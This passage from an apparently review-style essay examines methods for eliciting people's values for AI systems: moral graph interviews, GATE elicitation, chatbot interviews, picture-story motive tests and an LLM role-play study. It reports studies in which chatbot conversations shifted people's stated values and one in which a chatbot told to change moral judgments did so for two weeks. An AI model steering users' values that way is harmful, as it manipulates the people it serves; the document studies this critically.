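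Either way, the figures measure acceptance. That matters for the paper's purpose, since people who have to live with a model's behaviour have good reason to ask whether the process behind it was fair. But the trial didn't test whether a card predicts anything its owner does or decides (criterion validity), and it didn't interview anybody a second time to see whether the same card came out (test-retest reliability). GPT-4 could have achieved the 97% completion rate by writing something agreeable for everyone.

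Participants looked at a mix of cards from their own prompt and the other two, and picked those that would be wise to apply to their own. They picked 38.2% of the cards from their own prompt and 38.3% of the cards from the others. Klingefjord and colleagues read this as evidence that values generalise to new situations. It could equally mean that the cards are less specific than claimed. If a card written for a question about homework seems just as apt for a question about abortion, it may fit almost any question.

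A card may also describe the adviser someone wants rather than the values she lives by, because the interview asks what *ChatGPT* should consider. The authors concede that the best values for an AI system may differ from those for a human in the same position.

These results are from 2024 and are based on GPT-4 and American participants. The authors wrote at the time that they were training a model on a new, larger graph. *Full-Stack Alignment*, from December 2025, builds on the method and cites the 2024 paper as a demonstration of it.

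### Predicting decisions from a model's questions

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) had already tested whether a model can use an interview to predict a user's decisions on new cases, which the moral graph trial did not test. In its method, *generative active task elicitation* (GATE), a language model writes each question based on the user's earlier answers. A model then reads the transcript and makes the predictions.

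Each of the study's 388 participants spent up to five minutes on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text look like valid email addresses. GPT-4 asked some participants open questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and invented cases for others to judge. Another group instead wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. For articles only, two more groups labelled ready-made examples. Everyone then answered yes or no to a set of new cases, and GPT-4 estimated the probability of a "yes" to each. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person answered yes and 0.2 if they answered no.

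GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the scoring also rewarded speed. For articles, the questions also led to significantly better predictions than labelled examples did. Users generally found answering the questions no harder than writing a paragraph, and often easier.

The results for stolen bread, the only moral subject, are weaker. Asking users questions led to significantly better predictions than knowing nothing about them. Yes-or-no questions also led to better predictions than written paragraphs, but with about 30 people per method the difference was not significant. So people's answers to a model's questions seem to reveal something about their moral judgments, though perhaps no more than they would have written unprompted.

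In the email task, one participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, but minutes later accepted one ending in .edu, so he evidently didn't hold the rule he had stated. A values card could misstate its owner's values in the same way, and asking the owner to judge a few concrete cases would be a quick way to check.

Later tests have been less encouraging or less relevant. *TO-GATE* (2025) trained a model to ask better clarifying questions and reports improved results, but GPT-4 simulated the conversations, and the paper acknowledges that real people may differ. This is a serious limitation for studying values, because when Li and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the simulations behaved much like humans on articles and emails but not on moral questions.

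In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), a language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. It asked ten open questions on fixed areas of psychology and three to five follow-ups that depended on the answers. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas, most of them multiple-choice, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers.

| What the prediction used | Accuracy |
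|---|---|
| The full interview | 40.0% |
| The interviewer's summary | 38.8% |
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| The most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

An hour of conversation did not measurably improve accuracy. The study is small, but its confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than about three percentage points. Tailoring the follow-up questions also made little difference. For the 26 people who answered both kinds, accuracy was 40.2% with tailored follow-ups and 39.4% with four fixed ones.

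Su and colleagues then had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, go through the 453 wrong predictions on multiple-choice questions. In 85% of them it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. The same transcripts did help GPT-5 guess people's Myers-Briggs personality types. The interviews had captured what the participants were like in general, which turned out to say little about what they would choose.

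The five-minute interview most likely helped because GPT-4 asked about stealing bread and then predicted judgments about stealing bread. The hour-long interview, which did not help, covered a person's life, and the dilemmas came from elsewhere. The baselines may also explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues did not compare their predictions with the majority answer, so some of the improvement may have come from GPT-4 learning what most people think about stolen bread. If relevance is the main reason, a values card should be most useful for dilemmas similar to the one that produced it, and a 38.3% selection rate is too little evidence that it carries over to very different ones.

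### Whether the conversation changes the answer

Klingefjord and colleagues note with approval that participants came away with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. If values are partly a matter of putting things into words, as Taylor thinks, an interview that helps people do so benefits them. But this help complicates measurement, because the woman who arrived with a slogan and left with "Religious Adherence" may have discovered what she cared about, or she may have accepted GPT-4's phrasing.

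In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether talking to a language model changes the values people report. Their preregistered study had 200 American adults, 50 in each of four groups, and three rounds. In each round, participants read a real dilemma from Reddit, wrote advice for the person who had posted it, and completed a third of the PVQ-RR (19 portraits, one for each value). The dilemmas, which all set personal interests against obligations to others, concerned a better-paid job in another city, a sports scholarship that a stepfather opposed, and a move away from a family that depended on the person's help.

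Only the second round differed between groups. Three groups discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice. They sent at least five messages unless a ten-minute limit came first. The models had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" without recommending anything or promoting any values, and their prompt didn't name specific values. The fourth group read a fixed text of about 350 words, compiled from the output of the same three models, which restated the considerations already in the dilemma. Nobody had AI help in the third round.

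The main outcome was a single score, calculated from the centred ratings:

personal focus = average of openness to change and self-enhancement − average of conservation and self-transcendence

The averages weight each higher-order value by its number of portraits. A positive score means that the person ranks her own interests above her relations with others. To estimate the effect of a conversation, the researchers subtracted the change in the fixed-text group from the change in each chat group:

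effect = (chat group after − before) − (text group after − before)

Right after the conversation, personal focus had risen by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, on ratings that run from 1 to 6. These effects are 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 standard deviations, which is small to medium and similar to the effects of experiments designed to change people's values. All three were statistically significant, and the study found no reliable difference between the models. The average participant had started slightly on the social side, and all three chat groups ended up on the personal side. If Ines had scored −0.20 before a conversation with a typical effect, she would have scored about +0.18 after it, and a system that stored only the sign of the second score would wrongly record her as personally focused.

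Almost all of the shift came from participants giving higher ratings to self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. Centred scores for self-transcendence, which covers caring about other people, also fell, but largely because participants' average rating across all the portraits had gone up while their raw ratings of self-transcendence barely moved.

By the end of the third round, the effect was gone. The chat groups differed from the fixed-text group by between −0.06 and +0.08 points, and none of these differences was significant. The round took about six minutes and introduced a new dilemma, so the effect may have worn off with time or may have been tied to the dilemma people had just discussed. If it was tied to that dilemma, it could return whenever Ines thinks about the dilemma again.

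Rahman and colleagues suspect that the direction of the shift reflects a Western, individualist slant that other researchers have found in commercial models, but the experiment can't confirm this. The chat groups also spent about four minutes longer on the second round than the fixed-text group, and the extra time thinking about somebody's career could have caused some of the shift. Participants' opinions of their chatbot didn't predict how far they shifted, so asking users whether an interviewer seemed fair would probably not reveal its influence.

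Rahman and colleagues therefore warn that a profile collected straight after a conversation may partly record the conversation. They suggest measuring values beforehand, measuring them again after a delay, or using an independent method. In the moral graph trial, participants approved their cards and voted on other people's immediately after talking to GPT-4. That interviewer asked about values openly, while the thinking partners avoided the subject, so the comparison isn't exact. But an open interviewer may be no less influential, since research that Rahman and colleagues review indicates that merely asking people to reflect on their values can change what they report.

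Li and colleagues looked for such an influence and found none. For each test case, about the same proportion of people said yes after answering GPT-4's questions as after writing a paragraph. This is somewhat reassuring, but the questions could have moved individuals in opposite directions without changing the overall proportion, and an interview may change people's ratings of achievement without changing their verdict on stolen bread. It is also unclear whether the shift in the 2026 study affected anyone's decisions. Participants reused words and ideas from their chats in their advice, but the researchers didn't score which option the advice favoured.

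An interviewer that tries to change people's views could do more lasting damage. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Teng and colleagues instructed a chatbot to shift people's moral judgments. Five minutes of conversation with it changed those judgments for two weeks, while conversations with a neutral chatbot did not change them. Participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing.

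People can also endorse a plainly wrong description of their own views, which psychologists call *choice blindness*. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave 160 people a paper survey of moral opinions, then used a conjuring trick to reverse the meaning of two statements without changing the ratings. For example, someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. When the experimenter asked people to explain their answers, 69% failed to notice at least one of the two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier.

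This weakens the evidence from people's approval of their cards. If so many people will defend the reverse of their own answer, a participant's acceptance of a reasonable-sounding card from GPT-4 doesn't show that the card is accurate. However, the survey deceived people about what they had written, whereas the interviewer invited corrections, and the woman with the "Religious Adherence" card repeatedly offered the same correction. A fairer test would show participants one card from their own interview and one from a stranger's, without saying where either came from, and count how often they pick their own. Yun and colleagues ran a similar blind comparison between two charts of each person's values, and 75% preferred the chart from their questionnaire to the one a model had inferred from their chats.

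## Stories about pictures compared with questionnaires on motives

People who approve a model's description of their values may just be accepting its wording. Researchers can avoid this problem by not asking people to describe themselves. Since the 1950s, psychologists have shown people pictures, asked for stories about them, and inferred the storytellers' motives from what the characters do and feel. They have often also given these people questionnaires about the same motives, which makes this the longest-running comparison between storytelling and self-report.

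Most of the research concerns three motives. According to Schultheiss and Köllner (2021), people with a strong achievement motive enjoy mastering challenging tasks by themselves, those with a strong affiliation motive enjoy close and harmonious contact, and those with a strong power motive enjoy having an impact on others.

### From a picture to a score

In the Thematic Apperception Test, which the psychologist Henry Murray published in 1943, a person looks at ambiguous pictures and tells a story about each one, including what is happening, what led up to it and how it will end. According to Gruber and Kreuzpointner in *Measuring the Reliability of Picture Story Exercises like the TAT*, the central assumption is that storytellers identify with the main character and project their own needs into the story. David McClelland and his colleagues adapted the test for research. Their version, now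 known as the *Picture Story Exercise*, uses different pictures, written stories and fixed coding rules.

In *The reliability of a Picture Story Exercise measure of implicit motives*, Schultheiss, Liening and Schad (2008) gave a typical version of the exercise to 90 students at the University of Michigan. Each student saw eight pictures in random order, including a boxer, a couple by a river and a ship's captain. Each picture disappeared after ten seconds, and the student began writing a story with guiding questions in view. Such questions usually cover who the people are, what they think and want, what led to the scene and what will happen next. After four minutes, a message appeared with instructions to finish the story and move on.

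Two trained coders then searched the stories for *motive imagery*, using a manual that David Winter wrote in 1994. Coders score power when a character tries to have an impact on others, for instance by controlling, helping or impressing them. Achievement covers concern with a standard of excellence, shown by winning, accomplishing something unique or feeling disappointed by failure. Affiliation covers friendly relations and sadness about a separation. These rules come from experiments in which researchers aroused a motive in some people and looked at how their stories changed, so a coder doesn't have to guess what an image symbolises.

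Suppose Ines sees the captain talking to another man and writes five sentences:

| Sentence | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The captain orders a passenger to leave the bridge. | Power | He controls someone |
| It is raining hard. | None | |
| The passenger designed the ship's engine, the fastest ever built. | Achievement | A unique accomplishment |
| He misses his brother, who used to sail with him. | Affiliation | Sadness about separation |
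| In the end the two men share a pot of coffee. | Affiliation | A friendly activity |

Her story gets two points for affiliation and one each for power and achievement. At 44 words, it is about half as long as the average handwritten story in the Michigan study. A researcher would add up the points from all eight stories and then correct for length, because people who write more have more chances to score:

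corrected score = images found − images expected for that number of words

If Ines produced nine affiliation images in 900 words, and people who write that much average 8.3, her corrected score would be +0.7. If Marek produced eight in 600 words, where the average is 7.0, he would score +1.0, higher than Ines despite having fewer images. The correction worked well in Michigan. Students who typed wrote about 36% more than those who wrote by hand and included more imagery, but the two groups' corrected scores did not differ significantly.

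A motive test can use pictures without being implicit. The Multi-Motive Grid also shows people ambiguous scenes, but asks them to mark statements about the characters as true or false. Schultheiss (2021), commenting on *Discrepancies Between Explicit Feelings of Power and Implicit Power Motives*, argues that such grids measure something close to what questionnaires measure.

### The argument for two kinds of motive

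Researchers in this tradition call what the stories measure *implicit motives* and what questionnaires measure *self-attributed motives*. "Implicit" describes both the procedure and the motive, which supposedly works outside awareness. Thrash and Elliot (2002) point out that both kinds of motive energise and direct behaviour, which is why both count as motives.

McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger made the best-known case for the distinction in *How do self-attributed and implicit motives differ?* (1989). They wanted to explain why people's stories and questionnaires had given different results for the same motives since the first studies of achievement. Their case consists of four claims, each of which could be false even if the others were true.

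| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Story and questionnaire scores for the same motive are almost unrelated | A substantial correlation, after allowing for measurement error |
| People have no valid introspective access to their implicit motives | People predicting their own story scores accurately |
| Stories predict spontaneous behaviour over time, and questionnaires predict deliberate choices | Either measure predicting both kinds of behaviour better than the other does |
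| Two separate systems are at work, one driven by emotion and one by the person's self-image | A single system that explains all of these results |

On this theory, Ines might get a high affiliation score from her stories and a low one from a questionnaire, and both could be right. Over a year on the ward, she would often start talking with patients without planning to. But if a manager asked her to join the social committee, she would decline because she sees herself as a private person.

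The low correlation can't establish the theory by itself, because story scores that measured nothing would also fail to correlate with questionnaires. Supporting the theory also requires evidence that story scores predict something. The claim about introspection needs a separate test, especially since participants in the Implicit Association Test experiments predicted their own results fairly well.

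### How closely stories and questionnaires agree

Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, collected 167 correlations from 56 samples with 6,151 people. Schultheiss is one of the leading defenders of the picture-story method, but he and Köllner set criteria for including studies and also looked for unpublished ones.

| Motive | Corrected correlation | 95% confidence interval |
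|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.130 | 0.077 to 0.183 |
| Achievement | 0.139 | 0.080 to 0.198 |
| Affiliation | 0.116 | 0.050 to 0.182 |
| Power | 0.038 | −0.055 to 0.131 |

William Spangler's earlier meta-analysis, published in 1992 and limited to achievement, found an average correlation of 0.088 between story and questionnaire scores. A person's questionnaire score therefore barely predicts her score on the stories.

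Köllner and Schultheiss had expected the correlation for power to be near zero, because people may be reluctant to admit that they enjoy power. This explanation fits poorly with the theory, since people can only conceal a wish for power if they are at least partly aware of it. The difference may also be due to chance, because the confidence intervals for the three motives overlap.

Correlations in single samples ranged from −0.21 to 0.61, and sampling error accounted for only about 39% of the variation. Correlations tended to be higher in older studies and in those with more men. Students made up 47 of the 56 samples, so the results may not hold for other people.

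The "corrected" figures adjust for disagreement caused by unreliable measurement, using the same reasoning as the ceiling formula. But Köllner and Schultheiss measured the stories' reliability by agreement between coders, which averaged 0.86. This is a generous estimate, because two coders can agree perfectly about a story even if its author would write a very different one next time. Before the correction, the average correlation was 0.095. If the questionnaires have a reliability of 0.75 and the stories 0.52, a typical retest correlation after a month, the true correlation would be about 0.15. If the stories' reliability were only 0.20, a fairly typical alpha for them, it would be about 0.25.

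That difference matters to the theory. Köllner and Schultheiss consider a correlation of 0.10 to be independence for practical purposes, but 0.24 is perhaps too high for them to say the same. They also hold that alpha is the wrong statistic for picture stories, so the case for independence depends partly on a dispute about reliability. For someone designing an assistant, however, even a correlation of 0.25 is far too low for one measure to replace the other.

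### The dispute over reliability

When the Michigan students wrote about the same pictures two weeks later, their corrected scores correlated with the earlier ones at 0.61 for affiliation, 0.39 for power and 0.37 for achievement. Alpha, with each picture treated as an item, ranged from −0.02 to 0.43, compared with an average of 0.70 for the PVQ-RR's 19 values. Schultheiss and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis with somewhat better retest figures of 0.60 after a week, 0.52 after a month and 0.37 after a year.

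Critics have objected to such low internal consistency for decades. Doris Entwisle argued in 1972 that it makes a measure unlikely to predict anything, and Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb raised similar points in 2000. The scores also depend on who does the coding. The two Michigan coders had both passed the usual test, which requires more than 85% agreement with an expert on practice stories, but their achievement scores for the students correlated at only 0.70 in the first session and 0.77 in the second.

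John Atkinson offered the first defence of the low alphas. He thought that writing about a motive satisfies it for a while, much as eating reduces hunger, so a story full of achievement should be followed by one with less. Inconsistency between pictures would then be a sign that the test was working. David Reuman tested this in 1982 with 61 male students. Among those whose achievement scores varied most from story to story, the total score correlated at 0.62 with the number of arithmetic problems they attempted. Among those whose scores varied least, the correlation was 0.20. The result is striking, but both groups were small. Tuerlinckx, De Boeck and Lens later looked for satiation in a very large sample and found no sign that imagery in one story affected the next.

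Schultheiss and colleagues also reject Atkinson's explanation and propose another. They note that at a summer camp, one child regularly became aggressive when other children approached him but rarely when adults reprimanded him, while another child did the opposite. Each child behaved consistently within a situation but inconsistently across situations. People may respond to pictures in the same way. For example, one person might associate achievement with laboratories and another with the trapeze.

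To test this, the researchers correlated each student's pattern of scores across the eight pictures with the same student's pattern two weeks later, after removing the effects of story length and of how much imagery each picture usually evokes. The average correlation was 0.40 for affiliation, 0.24 for achievement and 0.21 for power. All three were significantly above zero, so people have some stable pattern of responses. But these correlations account for only 4% to 16% of the variance, and individuals differed widely. For power, the correlation was 0.85 for one student and −0.34 for another.

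Even if this defence is right, it limits what the total score means. If Ines associates affiliation with cafés but not with ships, her score depends on how many pictures of cafés the researcher happened to include. Eight pictures cover only a small sample of the situations in a person's life, and she might rank differently with another eight.

Gruber and Kreuzpointner concede that the usual reliability estimates for picture stories are mostly unacceptable, but they blame the way reliability is calculated. They treat coding categories as the items instead of pictures, and this generally produced higher consistency in three datasets. Their method can show that someone who writes about wanting success also tends to write about enjoying it, but it doesn't show that she does so whatever the picture.

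### What the scores predict

A measure this noisy can still be useful if it predicts behaviour. Spangler's meta-analysis compared stories and questionnaires as measures of achievement motivation and found that both correlated positively with outcomes, stories somewhat more strongly on average. The correlations were strongest for stories when people found the task itself rewarding, and for questionnaires when the incentive came from other people. This fits the 1989 theory fairly well, although the theory distinguishes spontaneous behaviour from deliberate choice, which is not quite the same as distinguishing between types of incentive.

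In a later and larger study, *Reviving a psychometric measure*, Johannßen, Biemann and Scheffer trained a program on more than 200,000 coded answers from 40,000 people who had taken the Operant Motive Test, another picture-based measure. The motives it identified correlated with later academic success at about 0.2, which accounts for only about 4% of the differences in that success between people.

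The two measures may not predict strictly separate kinds of behaviour, either. Stoeckart, Strick and colleagues (2018), in *The implicit power motive predicts decisions in line with perceived instrumentality*, used power scores from stories about six pictures to predict decisions. If those decisions were deliberate, the result would count against a theory that questionnaires, rather than stories, predict deliberate choices. Defenders could answer that a quick choice in a laboratory is closer to spontaneous behaviour than to choosing a career, but then the theory needs a clearer rule for deciding beforehand which choices are spontaneous and which are deliberate.

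How well the stories predict behaviour may also depend on how closely the pictures resemble it. Schultheiss and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that pictures resembling a later task predict performance on it better than unrelated pictures that evoke the motive just as strongly. This would fit the evidence from language-model interviews, which seemed to help only when the questions and the decisions were about the same subject.

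### Coding by language models

Coding stories by hand is slow, and researchers have tried to automate it since the 1960s. Early programs counted words from a dictionary, which worked poorly because imagery depends on more than individual words. Three recent programs instead use language models trained on stories coded by experts. These models only classify sentences and are much smaller than the ones behind current chatbots.

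Nilsson and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'*, trained their models on 85,028 sentences. For people whose stories the models had not seen, agreement with human coders was 0.85 for achievement, 0.87 for power and 0.89 for affiliation. These figures are intraclass correlations, which equal 1 when two sets of scores are identical. In the earlier studies the paper lists for comparison, agreement between single human coders averaged 0.75 to 0.82. Those coders read different stories, so the comparison supports the title's claim only loosely.

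Better evidence comes from a check on the sentences where the models and the original coders strongly disagreed. Three new coders read them and agreed with the models in 85% of cases, so many of the models' apparent errors were probably mistakes by the original coders. Some sentences have no obvious answer. The new coders disagreed, for example, about a sentence describing an election as a duel between two candidates. An election is a competition, which suggests achievement, but the winner gains control over others, which suggests power.

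Ring (2026), in *Comparing automated Implicit Motive models*, ran all three programs on 1,358 sentences from Winter's training manual, in which experts had found 473 instances of motive imagery. The table shows each program's sentence-level correlation with the expert codes and its hits and false alarms.

| Program | Power | Achievement | Affiliation | Images found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
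| Pang and colleagues | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 373 | 64 |
| Nilsson and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 358 | 187 |
| Brede and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 305 | 145 |

Ring helped to develop the program that did best, which Pang, Ring and Huang (2026) describe as reaching or approaching a correlation of 0.85 on this benchmark. Brede and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Coding Implicit Motives in Picture Story Exercises*, claim accuracy comparable to that of experts for theirs, which also handles several languages. The benchmark results are less flattering. (Simple percentage agreement would hide this. A program that never found any imagery would match the experts on 88% of the decisions.)

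Most of the gap between Nilsson and colleagues' correlations of 0.85 to 0.89 and their benchmark results comes from the unit of analysis. On single sentences from their own data, the correlations were already only 0.67 to 0.74. Adding up the scores for a person's sentences cancels out many of the errors, so a program that often miscodes a sentence can still score a set of stories well. A system with only a few lines from Ines would not have this advantage.

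The programs also do worse on some material. In an earlier version of Nilsson and colleagues' models, agreement about achievement fell to 0.19 for stories about the couple by the river. People seldom write about achievement when they see that picture, so coders have little to agree on. In *Motivational Computing* (2026), Ring reports that his team's program does poorly on idioms, metaphors and less explicit wording. He advises researchers to keep checking scores by hand, especially for kinds of text outside the training data. Role-play narratives are one such kind, and social media posts may be another. *Who We Are, Where We Are* (2026) applied Nilsson and colleagues' models to posts by people who had chosen their own subjects and usually weren't inventing characters.

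Automation largely resolves the complaint that scores depend on the coder, since the same program gives the same text the same score every time. But it can't make people write more consistent stories. If Ines's power score changes in two weeks because she imagined something different, even a perfect coder would record the change. Automated coding could help indirectly by making it practical to collect many more stories from each person.

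### Reaction times as an alternative

Reaction-time tests require neither self-description nor the coding of stories. Researchers have built versions of the Implicit Association Test for achievement and power, and Rawolle, Schultheiss and Schultheiss (2013), in *Relationships between implicit motives, self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments*, call the first validation results encouraging. There is much more evidence on the test's use for attitudes. Köllner and Schultheiss cite a meta-analysis of 126 studies in which its results correlated with self-reports at 0.24, more than picture stories usually do. But its retest stability is only moderate, roughly like that of the stories, and its correlations with behaviour are usually small. It is therefore better suited to research on groups than to deciding what one person cares about. The researcher also has to choose the pair of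 categories in advance.

### Why a motive is not yet a value

A motive is a capacity to enjoy a certain kind of reward. *Stability of and Changes in Implicit Motives* defines implicit motives as lasting tendencies to seek some classes of incentives and avoid others. These motives apply across many situations, as values do, but a person need not consider them important or judge her options by them. Ines could enjoy influencing people and still think that enjoyment is a bad reason to take a job.

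The theory of two motives makes the same distinction. In Köllner and Schultheiss's summary, values belong to the explicit system, together with beliefs and goals. If so, a conflict between Ines's stories and her PVQ-RR profile doesn't show that either is wrong, and nobody could use the stories to correct the profile. Oyserman allows that values can operate unstated. Someone who agrees might count some values as implicit, but would then have to explain how to tell an unstated value from something Ines merely finds pleasant.

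The categories don't match either. Helping someone can count as power imagery, because it has an impact on another person, whereas the PVQ-RR treats helping people close to the respondent as benevolence. A nurse who writes about nurses could therefore get a high power score for stories she would describe as about care. None of the three motives covers privacy, so if all of Ines's characters guarded their secrets, a coder would record nothing unless the secrecy also involved a friendship, a competition or power over somebody.

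## A role-playing game interpreted by a language model

*An Anthropologist LLM to Elicit Users' Moral Preferences Through Role-Play* (De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti, 2025) describes a tabletop role-playing game designed to elicit players' moral preferences about digital privacy. Players decided what their characters did, and a researcher acted as *game master*, describing the scenes and the consequences. A language model then read the notes on each player and predicted how that player would answer new questions about privacy.

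### Unfinished stories as a forerunner

Liao and Muller (2019) had tried a simpler method in *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*. A *design fiction* is a story about a technology that doesn't exist yet. In their participatory version, the story stops at a decision and prospective users finish it.

In "The Nanny Bot", two parents are going back to full-time work and need a robot to look after their baby for an hour or two at the end of the day. They visit a website called the Bot Store, copy the settings their friends chose, and start changing them. The story breaks off as they consider the robot's personality, skin colour and gender.

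Six volunteers were interviewed or given writing tasks, and a group tried the story in a short workshop. Interviews brought out people's reasons better, while those who wrote went further into what happened after the purchase. The workshop group listed features the shop should offer, since its members might never have agreed on one robot. Liao and Muller found some values that appear on standard lists for technology designers, such as trust and accountability, and others specific to childcare, such as passing on a family's language and habits.

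In another story, participants considered whether the owner of an apple orchard should use robot pickers or migrant workers. They rejected the choice and suggested, for example, employing people for the most expensive varieties and robots for the rest, an answer that a form with only two options could not have recorded.

Liao and Muller wanted to know what the designers of a childcare robot should consider, so they did not need to test whether a person's story predicted that person's later decisions. The role-playing study did test this, but its questions had only two boxes.

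### Why look for values in play?

De Ninno and colleagues argue that values are often implicit and not fully accessible even to the people who hold them. They take this view from anthropologists who study lived experience and storytelling, especially Arthur Kleinman, who uses "local moral world" to mean the values and meanings through which people make sense of their lives in a particular setting. On this account, a value is a pattern in how someone responds to situations and other people, and a list of universal categories will miss much of it.

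Ines's concern for privacy would then have no fixed strength for a questionnaire to measure. It would appear when a colleague picked up her prescription, and would depend on who the colleague was and what had happened last time. De Ninno and colleagues therefore look for regularities in what players decide, and for the emotions, memories and relationships behind those decisions, rather than trying to label players' values.

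The argument combines the claim that values depend on context with the claim that people can't report them. Ines might be able to explain whom she wants privacy from if someone asked about the staff room rather than life in general. The study offers some support for attending to context but doesn't test whether the players could have reported the same things if asked.

### A scam in eight scenarios

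The ten players, five women and five men, were between 21 and 66 years old. Five had taken part in earlier research with role-playing games, and the researchers found the others through acquaintances. They played in two groups on the same day. One group took an hour and 24 minutes, and the other, which argued more, took two hours and six minutes.

The researchers avoided fantasy and disaster settings because their strong moral cues might restrict what players felt free to do. They also encouraged players to create characters similar to themselves. The game is therefore quite different from one in which Ines plays a village doctor.

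The story begins with an apparently official message about a prize draw. If the players pursue it, they reach an empty office with an unattended computer, which prompts them to log in with Italy's digital identity system before a three-minute countdown ends. Whatever they do, the computer then unlocks and reveals folders of their own personal data. In later scenarios, they can use illegal software to trace the culprit, and can also register a credit card to access the records of a shared workspace. In the end, they discover that the messages came from the game master's account.

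De Ninno and colleagues say they are studying *soft ethics*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi's term for moral choices that the law leaves open. Some of their scenarios don't fit this description. According to their notes, using the office computer without authorisation would be a crime, so a player who refuses may simply be obeying the law.

The data came from several sources:

- A *player sheet*, on which players chose adjectives to describe themselves and said which aspects of their character most strongly guided their choices.
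- A diary of decisions, reasons, emotions, regrets and disagreements with other players.
- The questions that players put to ChatGPT, which they could consult during the game. Most concerned cookies, public Wi-Fi and lost passwords.
- The researcher's field notes.
- A group discussion after the game, in which players compared their decisions with their own experiences.

The researcher combined all this into a *narrative table* for each player. The table also described the player's knowledge of technology, view of privacy and usual behaviour online.

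### The concierge

In the fifth scenario, the players leave the office and meet a concierge who wants help setting up a Google account, choosing a secure password and avoiding fraudulent advertisements. They can help him properly, help him hastily or refuse. They don't know that he can direct them to a forum for victims of the same scam.

Suppose Ines and Marek had been in one of the groups and both had helped. Their narrative tables might have contained these rows:

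| | Ines | Marek |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Helps | Helps |
| Emotion | Pity | Impatience |
| Interaction | Offers before anyone else speaks | Agrees after two others insist |
| Reason in the diary | Her father once lost money to a fake advert | The man may have seen who used the office |
| Self-criticism | None | Would have walked on if alone |

Ines and Marek would look identical in a log of their choices. The notes suggest that Ines would help a stranger elsewhere, while Marek might do so only if he expected something in return or other people were watching. The researchers anticipated this ambiguity, and their notes on the scenario mention altruism and empathy, but also an interest in information and possible disagreement within the group.

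The real players had different reasons too. G05 was used to helping others with technology, and G09 associated the concierge with old age or a lack of digital skills. The decision came partly from the group's discussion.

Only one later test question resembles this scenario. It asks whether the player would unlock a stranger's phone, left in a café, to find its owner. G05's helpfulness might favour doing so, but respect for the owner's privacy would count against it.

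### What the profiles contained

De Ninno and colleagues told the model, a customised GPT-4o, that it was an expert in social anthropology. They asked it to profile each player's digital literacy, online habits, patterns of behaviour and values, and understanding of their own relationship with the digital world. They also gave it a description of the game and a long introduction to anthropological methods. The introduction explained, for example, that a hesitation might signal a moral conflict and that a choice might draw on a personal memory.

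Some of the notes were very specific. G02 refused to go to the police about the scam because the authorities had neglected an earlier report of a similar problem. G04 chose "anxious" as a self-description, hesitated during the game, deferred to the group, and later recalled being scammed online. G10 had received many calls from fake travel agents offering a free trip, found the opening scenario too familiar, and left the game early. The researchers thought G10 was sceptical of familiar risks but less careful with unfamiliar ones. That pattern is useful for an assistant to know, and an average score for caution would not show it.

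The published example profile is vaguer. It describes G02 as "a liminal figure, situated between digital competence and moral vulnerability", whose every click is a negotiation between trust, doubt and a desire for agency. Much of this could describe almost any phone owner. The excerpt omits the unanswered report to the authorities, the detail most likely to help predict a decision.

In the 2025 version of the study, the model predicted G05's answers more accurately when it had the anthropological instructions, but they made no difference to accuracy for G06, G08 or G10. G10 had stopped playing, so the model could hardly have learned much more about that player with the instructions.

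### Predicting the players' answers

A few days after the game, the players answered ten yes-or-no questions about new situations, such as whether to connect to a free airport Wi-Fi network, open an urgent attachment that seems to come from an employer, or buy heavily discounted shoes from an unknown website. The model predicted each player's answers, and the researchers counted how many it got right. The accuracy figures changed slightly in the paper's 2026 revision.

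| What the model received | 2025 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative tables only | | 51% |
| Tables and a description of the game | 70% | 68% |
| Tables, description and anthropological framing | 80% | 81% |

If all ten players answered all ten questions, 81% means 81 correct predictions out of 100. A simple 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 87%. This treats the 100 answers as independent, but a model that misunderstands Ines will probably get several of her answers wrong. The usual correction divides the number of answers by

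1 + (answers per person − 1) × correlation within a person

If the correlation were 0.10, the divisor would be 1.9, so the 100 answers would be equivalent to about 53 independent ones. The interval would widen to roughly 68% to 89%. Nobody can calculate the real correlation without the individual results.

The evidence that the anthropological framing helps looks stronger than these wide intervals suggest, because both set-ups were trying to predict the same players' answers. In the 2025 version, the framing improved accuracy for seven players, made no difference for three and reduced it for none. If the framing had no effect and the players' results were independent, all seven differences would be in the same direction in only about one in 64 studies. But the players answered the same ten questions, so a general change in how the model answered could have raised many of their scores.

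### The missing baseline

In all ten questions, "yes" is the riskier or more intrusive answer, so a program that always predicted "no" would be right whenever a player was cautious. If the players gave 75 cautious answers out of 100, this program would score 75% without using any information about them. If they gave 81, it would match the anthropological model's score.

De Ninno and colleagues report neither this baseline nor how many players said "yes" to each question. Without those counts, readers cannot tell how much of the 81% came from understanding individuals. The players had just spent a long time thinking about a scam, so it would not be surprising if many of their answers were cautious.

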